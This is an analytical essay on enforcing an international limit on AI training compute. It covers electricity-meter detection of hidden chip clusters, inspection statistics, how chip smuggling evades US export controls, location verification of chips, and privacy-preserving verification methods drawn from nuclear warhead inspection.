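A load of this kind would be very unusual in a private home, so inspectors could concentrate on businesses. Of the 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States, only about 943,000 use more than 25 kilowatts on average, and most of these use much less when they are closed. In a sample of 796 measured buildings that averaged more than 50 kilowatts, only six had nearly constant use. If the same share held for all 943,000, a search for constant loads would flag about 7,000 buildings that have ordinary reasons for using power around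 the clock. Inspectors could visit that many, since the Occupational Safety and Health Administration already carries out about 30,000 inspections of American workplaces a year.

Utilities already find hidden loads of this size. In the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing power at about 4,000 sites, each using roughly 20 to 40 kilowatts, by Parshall's estimate. BC Hydro compared the electricity it sent down each line with what customers' meters recorded, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80 percent. The utility had a strong reason to look because it was losing money, and no government was protecting the growers.

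The same records can threaten privacy. Sacramento's utility gave the police lists of customers whose power use averaged more than 3.8 kilowatts, so that officers could look for cannabis. That is a seventh of what 16 H100s use, and a large house with electric heating might exceed it in winter. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued. A rule against AI clusters could use a far higher cut-off and exclude homes, but the authorities would have to keep to those limits once they had the data.

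Meter data cannot rule out hidden AI computing at every business. Parshall estimates that about 235,000 American sites already use so much electricity that an extra 26 kilowatts would not stand out. The analysis also leaves out sites that generate their own power.

More importantly, it assumes that the investigators trust the meters. That is reasonable when a government is looking for private violators on its own territory, but not when China wants to know whether the American government is hiding a project, because American utilities would supply the data. Chinese officials could ask to install their own instruments, but detailed data on the American power grid could also be used for sabotage.

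### How many inspections would be enough?

When remote data is inconclusive, inspectors can visit sites at random. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 candidate sites are breaking the rules. Each visit has about a 95 percent chance of finding no violation, so the chance that n visits all find none is roughly 0.95ⁿ. After 58 visits, this chance falls to about 5 percent, so the inspectors have about a 95 percent chance of catching at least one violator.

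This works well only when many sites are in violation. For the same 95 percent chance, inspectors would need about 450 visits if five sites were in violation and 950 if only one were. In the original example, they would also need about twice as many visits if they recognised hidden chips only half the time.

Finding one site can expose all 50 if they belong to a single secret project. If they belong to 50 independent groups, 58 visits will find about three on average, leaving about 47 in operation.

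Parshall considers one project that splits a training run among many sites and must finish within two years. Each site has 16 chips, and the sites are spread among the 235,000 places where meter data would not reveal them.

| Training compute of the secret run | 16-chip sites needed | Inspections a year for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 13 | 24,112 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 131 | 2,649 |
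| 10²⁷ FLOP | 1,313 | 267 |

Larger runs are easier to catch because they need more sites. Every site also needs about one repair visit a year, so the operator of a large network has to trust more technicians, any of whom might report it. An agency like the workplace regulator could easily manage the number of inspections in the middle row. Assumptions that favour the violator more raise that number to about 40,000 a year for a run of 10²⁵ and 6,700 for one of 10²⁶.

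The treaty forbids training runs above 10²⁴, which is below the smallest run in the table. Under the table's assumptions, a run of that size would need only two sites, and inspectors would have to visit about 91,000 places a year. Random inspection therefore cannot enforce the treaty for runs near its limit. This matters little for now, because anyone can already download models trained with several times as much computing, but it would become a serious problem if better methods made a run of 10²⁴ dangerous.

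A 95 percent chance of detection may also be too low to deter a determined government. Parshall takes a standard result from the theory of inspections. A rational violator goes ahead if

chance of being caught < gain from success ÷ (gain from success + penalty if caught)

A 75 percent chance of detection is enough to deter a violation if the gain is worth three times the penalty, but detection has to reach 95 percent if the gain is worth 19 times the penalty. A government that expects superintelligence to bring lasting military supremacy might value success far more than that. Parshall estimates that raising detection from 95 to 99 percent takes only about 1.4 times as many inspections. Making the penalty credible might be harder than improving detection, since governments have often failed to punish the violations they detected.

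### How quickly the limits wear out

The limit of 16 chips assumes that nobody can do much harm with so few. In a year, 16 H100s that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second at 40 percent of capacity complete

16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 2 × 10²³ operations

A total of 2 × 10²³ operations is a fifth of the treaty's ceiling. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, work that takes 10²⁴ operations today will take 2 × 10²³ in about 1.5 years (log 5 ÷ log 3). At sixtyfold a year, the highest estimate that Peter Barnett cites, the same drop would take less than five months.

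Restrictions on research are meant to slow this improvement. Parshall uses Robi Rahman's assumption that methods would improve only 1.5-fold a year under a regime like MIRI's. This table applies all three rates, and its last two columns vary the amount of work and the number of chips.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Work that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today fits 16 H100s after | Work that takes 10²⁷ FLOP today fits 16 H100s after | Work that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today fits one H100 after |
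|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 3.9 years | 21 years | 10.8 years |
| 3-fold | 1.5 years | 7.7 years | 4.0 years |
| 60-fold | 5 months | 2.1 years | 13 months |

These are the times until an unmonitored cluster could do the work in one year, but a patient violator could start sooner and take longer. Many developers also train with less precise numbers, which roughly doubles an H100's speed and shortens the time in the threefold case for 10²⁴ from 1.5 years to 10 months. But small clusters have limited memory, and methods that save compute in a huge data centre may save less on 16 chips. MIRI also chose 10²⁴ as a safety margin, so reaching it is not necessarily dangerous.

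Averages can also mislead because progress sometimes comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. Another improvement of that size would close the fivefold gap at once.

If governments kept lowering the 16-chip limit in response, it would eventually cover ordinary computers, as Matthew Barnett warned. Scher and colleagues doubt that anybody could monitor those computers and think it would be morally wrong to try.

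### What governments could not undo

In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett, who also worked on MIRI's draft treaty, lists 15 developments that he thinks would end governments' ability to restrain AI. He classifies them by how hard they would be to reverse.

| How hard to reverse | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Training methods keep improving; new approaches need far less training compute; someone trains a catastrophically dangerous model; someone releases one; someone releases a model that can survive and spread without human help |
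| Difficult | Governments lose track of existing chips; they lose track of new ones; developers learn to train powerful models across scattered small sites; research restrictions fail; society comes to depend on AI; power spreads to more countries or major powers go to war |
| Reversible | Someone defeats the monitoring of chips; AI companies gain too much political influence; states refuse verification; nobody makes credible threats against violators |

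All five developments in the top row involve methods or models, which people can copy, and no authority can make researchers forget a better training method. By contrast, governments can change their minds about inspections within a few years, as Soviet leaders did in the 1980s, and search parties can find at least some lost chips.

Many of the developments also make others worse. For example, if states refuse to let rivals inspect them, losing track of chips becomes more damaging because nobody can check how many there are. Barnett adds that governments could add to the problem by stockpiling chips before an expected ban. A long public negotiation might therefore increase the hidden stock that inspectors later have to find.

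The classification rests on judgement rather than measurement. Barnett writes that there are no clear "points of no return", because nobody knows how many untracked chips are too many or can tell what a model will be able to do before it is trained. He concludes that governments should act early. The uncertainty supports light precautions, such as recording where large numbers of chips are. It gives less support to more restrictive ones, because if nobody can tell when the danger begins, governments might impose a ban many years before they need it.

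Barnett recommends measures much weaker than a ban. He wants governments to find existing chips, fit new ones with devices that report their location, keep chip manufacturing in a few countries, and exchange information with rivals. He also suggests selling fewer chips directly to small buyers, who would instead rent computing from large data centres. This would make chips much easier to count, but it would also give a few cloud companies more control over who can use AI hardware. Some of those companies are AI developers, whose political influence Barnett lists as a danger.

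### Why limits on research are harder to justify than limits on chips

MIRI's researchers dislike restricting research, which Scher and colleagues call "controversial and normally a bad idea", but see no other way to make the limits on chips last. The treaty would forbid research that advances general AI towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect. It would exempt narrow uses such as self-driving cars.

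Governments would rely on whistleblowers and intelligence, as well as the interviews that Barnett also suggests. Inspectors would also check that monitored training runs used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar method would suggest that somebody had done forbidden research. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to such research.

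A limit on chips affects few people directly, because hardly anyone owns half a million dollars' worth of AI hardware. Inspectors can count the chips without asking about their owners' opinions or contacts. A limit on research governs what people may investigate, publish and discuss with colleagues, so it restricts speech as well as business, even if it applies to fewer people than tax inspections do.

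Defining what the rule forbids is also much harder. A technique that lets a company train a self-driving car with half the chips may work equally well for a general model. Somebody would have to decide in advance whether the rule covered it, and cautious scientists would probably avoid lawful topics near the boundary. Barnett leaves the exact scope of the restrictions open, but thinks governments would need some restrictions if they wanted to restrain AI for more than a few months.

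Interviews would produce false positives too. Suppose 20,000 researchers are interviewed regularly and 20 of them work in a secret programme. If the interviewers suspect 90 percent of those 20 and 1 percent of everyone else, they will suspect 18 violators and about 200 innocent researchers. An inspector can clear a suspicious building by looking inside, but a researcher would find it much harder to prove that she has not been working on an idea in her head.

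Researchers could also escape the interviews by moving to an uncooperative country. To prevent this, a government would have to restrict where its scientists can travel or live, a step that limiting chips does not require.

Nuclear secrecy provides a partial precedent. American law restricts publishing information about nuclear weapons, and in 1979 the government persuaded a court to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. It dropped the case months later, after a newspaper published similar information. Secrecy probably helped more with the details of building a bomb, which depend on rare materials and practical experience. AI methods are easier to pass on, because researchers can often describe them in a few pages or share them as code.

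Still, rejecting research limits would not necessarily leave people with more freedom. If methods kept improving threefold a year, maintaining a ceiling of 10²⁴ operations would require monitoring individual chips after four years. The government would then have to choose between intrusive rules for tens of thousands of specialists and surveillance of a much larger number of computer owners. A short pause or a higher ceiling would largely avoid this choice. With a ceiling of 10²⁷ operations, the 16-chip limit could last more than seven years at the same rate of improvement, without any restrictions on research.

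### The charge of authoritarianism

Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse the treaty's powers to centralise AI hardware, monitor training and track researchers, but they argue that the current course is more dangerous. They expect the first group to control a superintelligence to be perhaps one to ten people under little public oversight, who might gain unrivalled economic and military power. In their view, the treaty would prevent this and allow time to build better institutions. They add that governments already hold similar powers, including extensive surveillance and restrictions on nuclear research, and that international control, narrow legal authority and transparency could reduce the risk of abuse.

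The rest of Scher and colleagues' case weakens this argument. A small group can use a superintelligence to rule only if it obeys them, and Scher and colleagues argue that developers are not on course to make one obey. Suppose that, without a treaty, there is an 80 percent chance that somebody builds a superintelligence, a 10 percent chance that its makers can control it if they build it, and a 50 percent chance that they seize power if they can control it. The risk of tyranny by this route is then 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 4 percent. The treaty reduces the overall risk of tyranny only if its own powers add less risk than the treaty removes. If the chance of control is 50 percent instead, the risk without a treaty is 20 percent, and the argument is much stronger.

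So the claim that the treaty protects liberty should appeal most to people who think superintelligence will be controllable, and they have the least reason to fear extinction. Someone who shares MIRI's pessimism would do better to argue that the treaty might be worth signing even if it made tyranny somewhat more likely.

The existing powers are weak reassurance, because they show that governments can adopt intrusive measures but not that they use them well. Sacramento's lists of electricity customers are a small example of the danger. International control may also do little to protect people from their own governments. On a joint council, the United States and China would each have strong reasons to complain if the other missed a data centre, but little reason to complain if the other questioned its own scientists too harshly. A government that already imprisons critics could justify doing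 so by saying that it was carrying out a treaty.

In the treaty's first year, most people would never meet an inspector, because they own far fewer than 16 AI chips and do no research on general AI. But Scher and colleagues think a halt may need to last decades, and by then agencies might be monitoring much smaller machines, using legal powers they had held for years.

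## What AI chip export controls show about enforcement

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted which AI chips China may buy. No treaty like the one MIRI proposed has ever been in force, so these controls are the closest thing to a real-world test of tracking AI hardware.

### How the controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, runs the controls. A company needs a licence from the bureau to send an advanced chip to China or to any firm with a Chinese parent, wherever that firm is. The bureau did not spell out the rule on parent companies until 31 May 2026. For 18 months before that, Chinese firms' foreign branches may have bought Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licences, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). Trump administration officials dispute that the rules ever had such a gap.

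Until recently a Chinese company could also rent chips that it was not allowed to buy, for example in a Malaysian data centre. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), a rule in force since 19 November 2026, requires a licence for chips going to data centres that supply a "significant volume" of computing to Chinese-owned companies. It exempts software that recommends products to shoppers or posts to social media users. Advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now need a licence too, because smugglers are especially likely to divert them from there. US-based companies are exempt in those five countries if the exporter files reports.

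Exporters do most of the checking on buyers. Nvidia usually sells chips to firms that build them into servers, and those firms often sell through several layers of distributors. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a working paper for the Center for a New American Security, Grunewald and Fist (2025) point out that the law gives exporters little reason to find out who ends up with the chips. An exporter commits a crime only by breaking the rules wilfully. The Bureau of Industry and Security can fine a company without proving that it knew of a violation, but is reportedly reluctant to do so. Its officers can visit buyers abroad, but Chinese law and a US-China agreement limit what they can investigate inside China.

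### How many chips get through

Grunewald and Fist estimate that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand banned chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. They did not count chips. They modelled two smuggling routes, guessed a range for each step from press reports, and had a computer draw thousands of random combinations. In one route, shell companies buy modest numbers from resellers. In the other, a cloud company in Southeast Asia orders chips for its own data centre and passes some of them on:

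smuggled chips = number of front companies × chips each one orders × share diverted

For this route, Grunewald and Fist assumed one to ten companies, with 10,000 to 100,000 chips each, and a diverted share of 40 to 99 percent. The lowest values give 4,000 chips and the highest give 990,000, which explains why the final range is so wide. They also say they probably underestimated the difficulties because they concentrated on how smuggling could succeed.

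Chinese online marketplaces provided a rough check, with 57 listings for banned servers and 75 for single chips. Sellers who stated their stock had about 1,200 chips each if they sold servers and 400 if they sold single chips. If the other sellers had similar stock, the listings would represent about 98,400 chips in total. Some listings were probably fake, while the largest deals would never appear on a public website.

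Six news outlets have reported large-scale smuggling, and Grunewald and Fist estimate that it came to tens or hundreds of thousands of chips in 2024. The individual deals they describe add up to far fewer. One Chinese buyer ordered 2,400 H100s for $120 million, or $50,000 per chip. At that price, the three largest deals come to about 12,000 chips, less than a tenth of their median estimate. Evidence since then makes large-scale smuggling more credible. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for tighter controls, says that smugglers moved more than $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips into China in three months of 2025. At $50,000 per chip, that would be more than 20,000 chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had previously said there was "no evidence" of diversion, but he told the Senate on 3 December 2026 that he believes smuggling is happening (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate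 scrutiny over AI and national security*). He maintains that Nvidia has obeyed the rules.

### Fake servers and real prosecutions

Smugglers have learned to pass inspections. The Chinese buyer of the 2,400 H100s used a broker in Malaysia, who helped it set up a shell company with a website and rented space in a data centre. The chips stayed there for some weeks in case Nvidia sent someone to inspect them, and then went to China.

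The largest prosecution concerns servers made by the American company Super Micro. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, described the case to Congress as a multi-billion-dollar scheme to divert servers through Southeast Asia (Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*). Prosecutors say the defendants sent the real servers to China and showed inspectors replicas. They allegedly used hair dryers to move labels between machines, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act*. On 8 December 2026 the Justice Department charged another man, Shuwei Sam Shao, with hiding that orders were for customers in China and for Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips. One of Shao's companies develops parts for Chinese missiles and radar, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and no court has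 yet tested the allegations.

Other cases are smaller. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas businessman had pleaded guilty over at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips that his company had exported or tried to export. In March 2026 it accused two Americans and a Chinese national of plotting to send China 600 restricted Nvidia chips worth $170 million, according to the Washington Examiner. At about $283,000 each, the 600 items were probably whole servers. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes similar methods across five prosecutions, including relabelled goods and companies that looked legitimate. One inspection involved 2,107 servers, which would hold about 17,000 chips at the usual eight per server.

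Kessler told Congress that the bureau's penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. But the three settlements he named, with Applied Materials, Cadence and Bosch, concerned chipmaking equipment, design software and electronics for cars and other uses. They show that the bureau can punish established companies with money and a reputation to lose. A shell company has neither, and its owners can replace it within days for a few thousand dollars.

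### The agency that enforces them

The Bureau of Industry and Security's enforcement unit has 299 positions and a $122 million budget in the 2026 fiscal year to enforce all export controls, not only those on AI chips. By comparison, 140,000 smuggled chips at $50,000 each would be worth $7 billion. The bureau's *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) reports an average workload of 26 cases and 19 further leads per agent. When Grunewald and Fist wrote, one officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia.

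The administration wants to expand the unit in 2027:

| | 2026 | Requested for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement budget | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement positions | 299 | 669 |
| Officers stationed abroad | 25 | 65 |

The administration requested $450 million for the whole bureau, up from $235 million, according to Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027*. A Senate bill would provide $414.2 million (Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*). These sums are small for a government that considers the chips vital to national security, so some of the smuggling reflects how little the United States has spent on preventing it.

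### Asking a chip where it is

An inspector can mistake a replica for a real server, but a replica cannot answer a question that only a real chip can answer. Location verification uses this. A trusted computer at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

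maximum distance = speed of light × time for the round trip ÷ 2

Suppose a computer in Singapore gets the answer within 10 milliseconds of sending its request. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond and the signal has to go both ways, so the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. The island of Hainan, in southern China, is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, and the Chinese mainland is farther, so the chip is not in either place. A smuggler can only delay an answer, so a chip in China cannot pass as one in Singapore unless somebody extracts its key.

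The test cannot find a chip that doesn't respond. Smugglers can disconnect their chips, but honest owners also have chips that break or sit in storage. If companies abroad owned 2 million chips and 2 percent of them stopped responding in a year for innocent reasons, investigators would have 40,000 false positives. Comparing customers would still help a good deal, because a customer whose chips all stopped responding a month after delivery would stand out.

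The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to track advanced chips abroad. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three options in the draft: inspecting facilities, having companies attest to where their chips are, or using location signals from the chips themselves. Only location signals would reliably expose a replica chip. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Bill Foster, a congressman co-sponsoring the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could do it. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 30 November Nvidia said it would require many of its cloud customers outside the United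 States to install software that can track chips for government audits.

Chinese officials object that a chip that reports to a foreign government is a security risk. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over possible "backdoors" in the H20, a weaker chip designed for the Chinese market, and cited American proposals to track chips. Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors and argued that hackers could exploit a built-in kill switch. A location check does not need a kill switch and reveals very little about the owner's work, but a Chinese buyer cannot easily confirm that the chip does nothing else, which is a small version of the transparency-security trade-off.

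Congress is considering two other bills alongside the Chip Security Act. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking machines, and give allied governments 150 days to adopt similar rules. By 9 December 2026 all three were in the House's final version of the annual defence bill, which Congress was expected to pass within days, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). Nvidia, with White House support, had persuaded Congress to drop a similar measure from the previous year's bill.

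### China's own chips

The table uses Grunewald and Fist's figures to estimate roughly where China's new training capacity came from in 2024. Each estimate is the number of chips multiplied by their peak speed and by the fraction of that speed that Grunewald and Fist assume developers achieve in training. The table leaves out chips made by SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer.

| Source | Chips | Training capacity (10¹⁸ operations per second) | Share |
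|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20, sold legally | 1 million | 90 | 18–24% |
| Nvidia H100, smuggled (median estimate) | 140,000 | 55 | 11–15% |
| Huawei Ascend 910C, with silicon from Taiwan | 750,000–1.1 million | 230–350 | 62–71% |

By this estimate, Huawei-designed chips provided about two thirds of the computing capacity China acquired, and including SMIC's output would raise that share. But TSMC, in Taiwan, made most of the silicon, and US officials have been investigating how Huawei obtained it. A single failure at this chokepoint may therefore have given China four to six times as much computing power as all smuggling did.

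These figures cover chips acquired in one year, not all the chips China now uses, and some of the silicon may have gone into chips finished later. Huawei's share of actual training was also much lower. Of 22 notable models built entirely in China by early 2025, only two used Chinese chips for training, partly because Nvidia's software is better.

### What chip controls do not reach

Restricting chips does not stop anyone from downloading a model. When OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120B in 2025, Chinese companies could run it on a small cluster of whatever chips they had, and tracking every Nvidia chip would not have prevented this.

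Developers can also learn from a stronger model without having its weights. In distillation, they put many questions to that model and train their own on its answers. The expensive original training has already been done on someone else's chips. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). The technique is common and not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. One American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason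 Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

Better methods also make up for missing chips. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) attributes recent Chinese advances to more efficient use of memory and to machine-generated training data, and treats these advances as a predictable response to the controls. Grunewald and Fist reply that DeepSeek trained its best-known early models on H800s, which were legal until October 2023 and only 10 to 30 percent slower than the chips sold elsewhere. DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Both accounts can be true, since a company short of chips has more reason to look for efficient methods but would still do better with more chips.

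### From export controls to a worldwide ban

The American controls are harder to enforce than a worldwide ban in one respect, because China does not help to enforce them. If China joined a ban, its police could visit the data centres that American officers cannot enter, and its customs officers could stop shipments from Malaysia. Under a ban, any advanced chip outside a registered site would also be evidence of a violation. At present, a smuggler can hide among thousands of lawful customers until the chips cross a border.

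But the controls have an easier goal, which is to slow a rival. They can do that even if 140,000 chips leak, as long as China would otherwise have bought many more. MIRI's ceiling leaves much less room for error. Even 10,000 H100s, the bottom of Grunewald and Fist's range, could reach it in three days if one owner combined them.

A ban would also require the United States to police its own companies. Nvidia, which lost sales to the export controls, resisted them for years, even though they let American developers buy as many chips as they can afford. A ban on large training runs would cost Nvidia and its American customers far more. Location checks would be little help against those customers, because an American company could break the ban without moving any chips from their recorded locations.

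## Tests of verification that reveals less

A location check shows where an AI chip is, but not what it is computing. Inspectors need information from inside the machine to learn that, and governments fear what else a rival could learn from it. Several research groups are therefore developing checks that establish one fact, such as whether a warhead is genuine or whether a company declared a training run, and reveal as little else as possible. They have tested the warhead checks on metal and uranium, but much of the equipment for the AI checks has been proposed and not yet built.

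### Comparing two warheads without seeing inside

Under past treaties, American and Russian inspectors verified the dismantling of missiles and bombers, but not of warheads. To do the same for warheads, they would have to tell real ones from dummies. Otherwise a country could hand over dummies and keep the weapons. A measurement detailed enough to expose a dummy would normally also reveal the warhead's design.

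In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed solving this problem by adapting the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for showing that a claim is true without revealing anything else. They explained it with marbles. A host wants to prove that two cups hold the same number of marbles without revealing the number. Out of the inspector's sight, the host fills two buckets, each with 100 marbles minus the number in a cup. The inspector chooses which cup to empty into which bucket, then counts the marbles in each bucket. If the cups match, both buckets hold 100, whatever the number in the cups was. If the cups held different numbers, the host could prepare a matching bucket for each, but the inspector would pair them wrongly half the time. After ten rounds, a cheating host has less than one chance in a thousand of going undetected.

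Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, replaced the marbles with neutrons. Their detectors contain droplets of superheated liquid that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them, so there are no electronics to hack. An inspection would go like this:

1. The inspector picks a reference warhead, for example from a deployed missile. The host claims that the other items are identical to it.
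2. With no inspector present, the host sends neutrons through a warhead of the same type and counts the bubbles at each detector position.
3. The host gives fresh detectors a "preload" of bubbles, chosen so that preload and expected reading add up to an agreed total.
4. The inspector decides at random which set of detectors goes with which item.
5. Both sides watch the neutron source run and then count the bubbles.

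Suppose the agreed total is 1,200 bubbles at one position, where the reference warhead lets through enough neutrons to produce 700, so the host preloads 500. A matching item brings the count to about 1,200, with a random scatter of about 35 (the square root of 1,200). A dummy that lets through enough neutrons for 900 bubbles brings it to 1,400. When the items match, the inspector sees only random numbers around 1,200, which she could have generated without a warhead. If the host cheats, the counts may reveal secrets, which gives the host another reason not to cheat.

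A cheating host can also prepare a false preload for a dummy and hope that the inspector pairs the two. With ten items and a test that misses one mismatch in ten, Philippe and colleagues calculate that the host has a 19 percent chance of escaping detection (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1). Three independent rounds would cut that to 0.7 percent.

In the experiment, patterns of steel and aluminium cubes under a hood stood in for warheads. When the hidden pattern matched the reference, the counts scattered around the agreed total as expected. The test clearly exposed three of four dummies, including one that differed by a single steel cube. The fourth had one aluminium cube in place of a steel one, and its result was borderline (p = 0.013). The team used one angle, one neutron energy and no nuclear material.

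Engel and Danagoulian (2019) tested an isotope-sensitive method in *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*. The host places a filter of secret composition in the beam, so the inspector can at most work out the combined mass and isotopes of the filter and warhead. If the filter contains 1 or 2 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium, the inspector can learn nothing useful about the warhead from this.

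That system still needed a digital recorder, and nobody can fully inspect a modern chip for hidden functions. Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, replaced the recorder with about 500 ordinary components, such as resistors and transistors, each large enough to check by X-ray. The circuit counts only neutrons that arrive within short time windows agreed in advance. Uranium-235 absorbs many of the neutrons in one window and few in the other, so the ratio of the two counts falls as the amount of uranium-235 rises. Highly enriched uranium gave a ratio of 0.372 ± 0.008, and depleted uranium, playing the dummy, gave 0.482 ± 0.016:

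difference ÷ combined uncertainty = (0.482 − 0.372) ÷ √(0.008² + 0.016²) ≈ 6

Chance would produce a gap that large about once in a billion tries. But the targets were thin plates, and the team has not yet tested plutonium or dummies that differ only in shape. The neutron generator was also erratic, and the result comes from the two days when it ran steadily.

The host also has to trust the inspector's equipment. In one procedure, the inspector supplies several copies and the host takes apart all but two. If the inspector has tampered with two copies out of ten, the chance that both are left intact is 1 in 45. If the inspector has tampered with only one, the chance that it is left intact is 1 in 5, so the host should ask for more than ten copies. Kowitt and colleagues note that no state has yet tried to verify the dismantling of warheads under an agreement with another state.

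### Six layers of checks on AI

Inspectors can compare a warhead with a reference because it doesn't change from day to day, but a data centre's work changes every hour, so they have to check a history of computations. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent "layers" for doing this at sites that use thousands of chips for months. Inspectors have to establish that declared work is what the operator says it is, and that no chips are doing undeclared work. A complete version of any layer could in principle establish both.

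| Layer | What it could show | What it could expose | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Which model and program ran | Everything the chip does, if the security fails | On sale, but doubtful against a state |
| Network taps | Whether the data traffic fits the declared work | Models and data, unless monitors keep only fingerprints | Designs |
| Analog sensors | Whether power use fits the declared work | How much computing happens, and when | Early measurements |
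| Whistleblowers | Violations that staff know about | Whatever the staff member passes on | Usable now |
| Interviews | Contradictions between staff accounts | Staff members' work and contacts | Usable now |
| Intelligence agencies | Anything they can obtain | Anything they can obtain | In use |

Some existing chips, such as Nvidia's H100, have a sealed mode that keeps data encrypted and signs a statement of which software is running. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a May meeting of more than 100 researchers, says that users have to trust the chip's designer and whoever manages the keys, that the mode's protection against physical attack is limited, and that it is not yet practical for the largest models. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) warns that existing chips may not withstand a well-resourced state.

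Cooperating companies can already use such methods. In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced the first "double-blind" evaluation of a proprietary model, which doesn't require the developer to hand over the model or the examiner to hand over the questions. *Building trust in proprietary model benchmarks using cryptographically secure environments* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) compares it to an exam whose questions the student has not seen. A test between two governments would be much harder, because either might attack the hardware.

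### How much does a check leak?

Even a yes-or-no answer reveals something, and a rival who can ask enough questions may piece together the secret. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) describes an AI auditor that reads the developer's files inside a sealed environment and answers an outsider's questions. A limit on the number of questions keeps the leak to about 80 bits per session, the equivalent of ten characters of plain text. At that rate, copying a terabyte of model weights would take 100 billion sessions. The limit protects short facts much less well, because 80 bits are plenty to reveal how large a model is or whether a secret project exists.

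Daley points to recent work on minimal disclosure that measured and reduced leakage in six narrowly defined verification tasks. He considers this progress on method but says it does not show that a whole monitoring regime could keep its secrets from a hostile state. Testing tasks one at a time would miss what a state could learn by combining answers from several of them.

Zero-knowledge proofs would remove the need to trust the chip. The developer publishes a commitment, a string of characters that fixes the model's weights without revealing them, and then supplies a mathematical proof that this model produced a given output. The obstacle has been the time proofs take, which *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) put at hundreds to thousands of seconds per token (a word or part of a word) for models the size of Llama 2, released in 2023. At 500 seconds per token,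 proving a 1,000-token answer would take nearly six days. Researchers at the AViD workshop thought real-time proofs for leading models were becoming plausible within years.

Proofs can also cover training. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes systems that combine proofs of every training step into one certificate. Another kind of proof takes less computation. An auditor chooses the inputs, and the developer proves that the finished model reaches a claimed score on them. The amount of computation does not depend on how long the training took.

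A proof whose contents reveal nothing secret can still leak information through its size or timing. If longer hidden reasoning takes longer to prove, a rival can learn about the reasoning by timing the proof. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) therefore requires that neither the size of a proof nor its arrival time depend on secrets.

A larger gap is that a proof covers only the computation it describes. A developer could supply a valid proof of a permitted training run while other chips in the same building ran a forbidden one. Someone still has to account for all the chips, which is what the taps and sensors are for.

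### Taps, meters and people

Copying everything that passes through a data centre's cables would give the inspector the operator's secrets. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes that taps on every cable between the site and the outside world record only hashes, short fingerprints that change if anyone alters the data. The auditor later picks some hashes, and the operator must send the matching data to a sealed facility for checking. If 1 percent of the traffic is fraudulent and the checks always detect fraud, 300 random samples have a 95 percent chance of catching some (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). The operator could still hide messages in the timing of signals, so the proposal adds a gateway to remove these hidden channels. According to the conference version, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), the method supplies raw evidence of how the chips were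 used, but inspectors need further checks to establish whether that use followed the rules.

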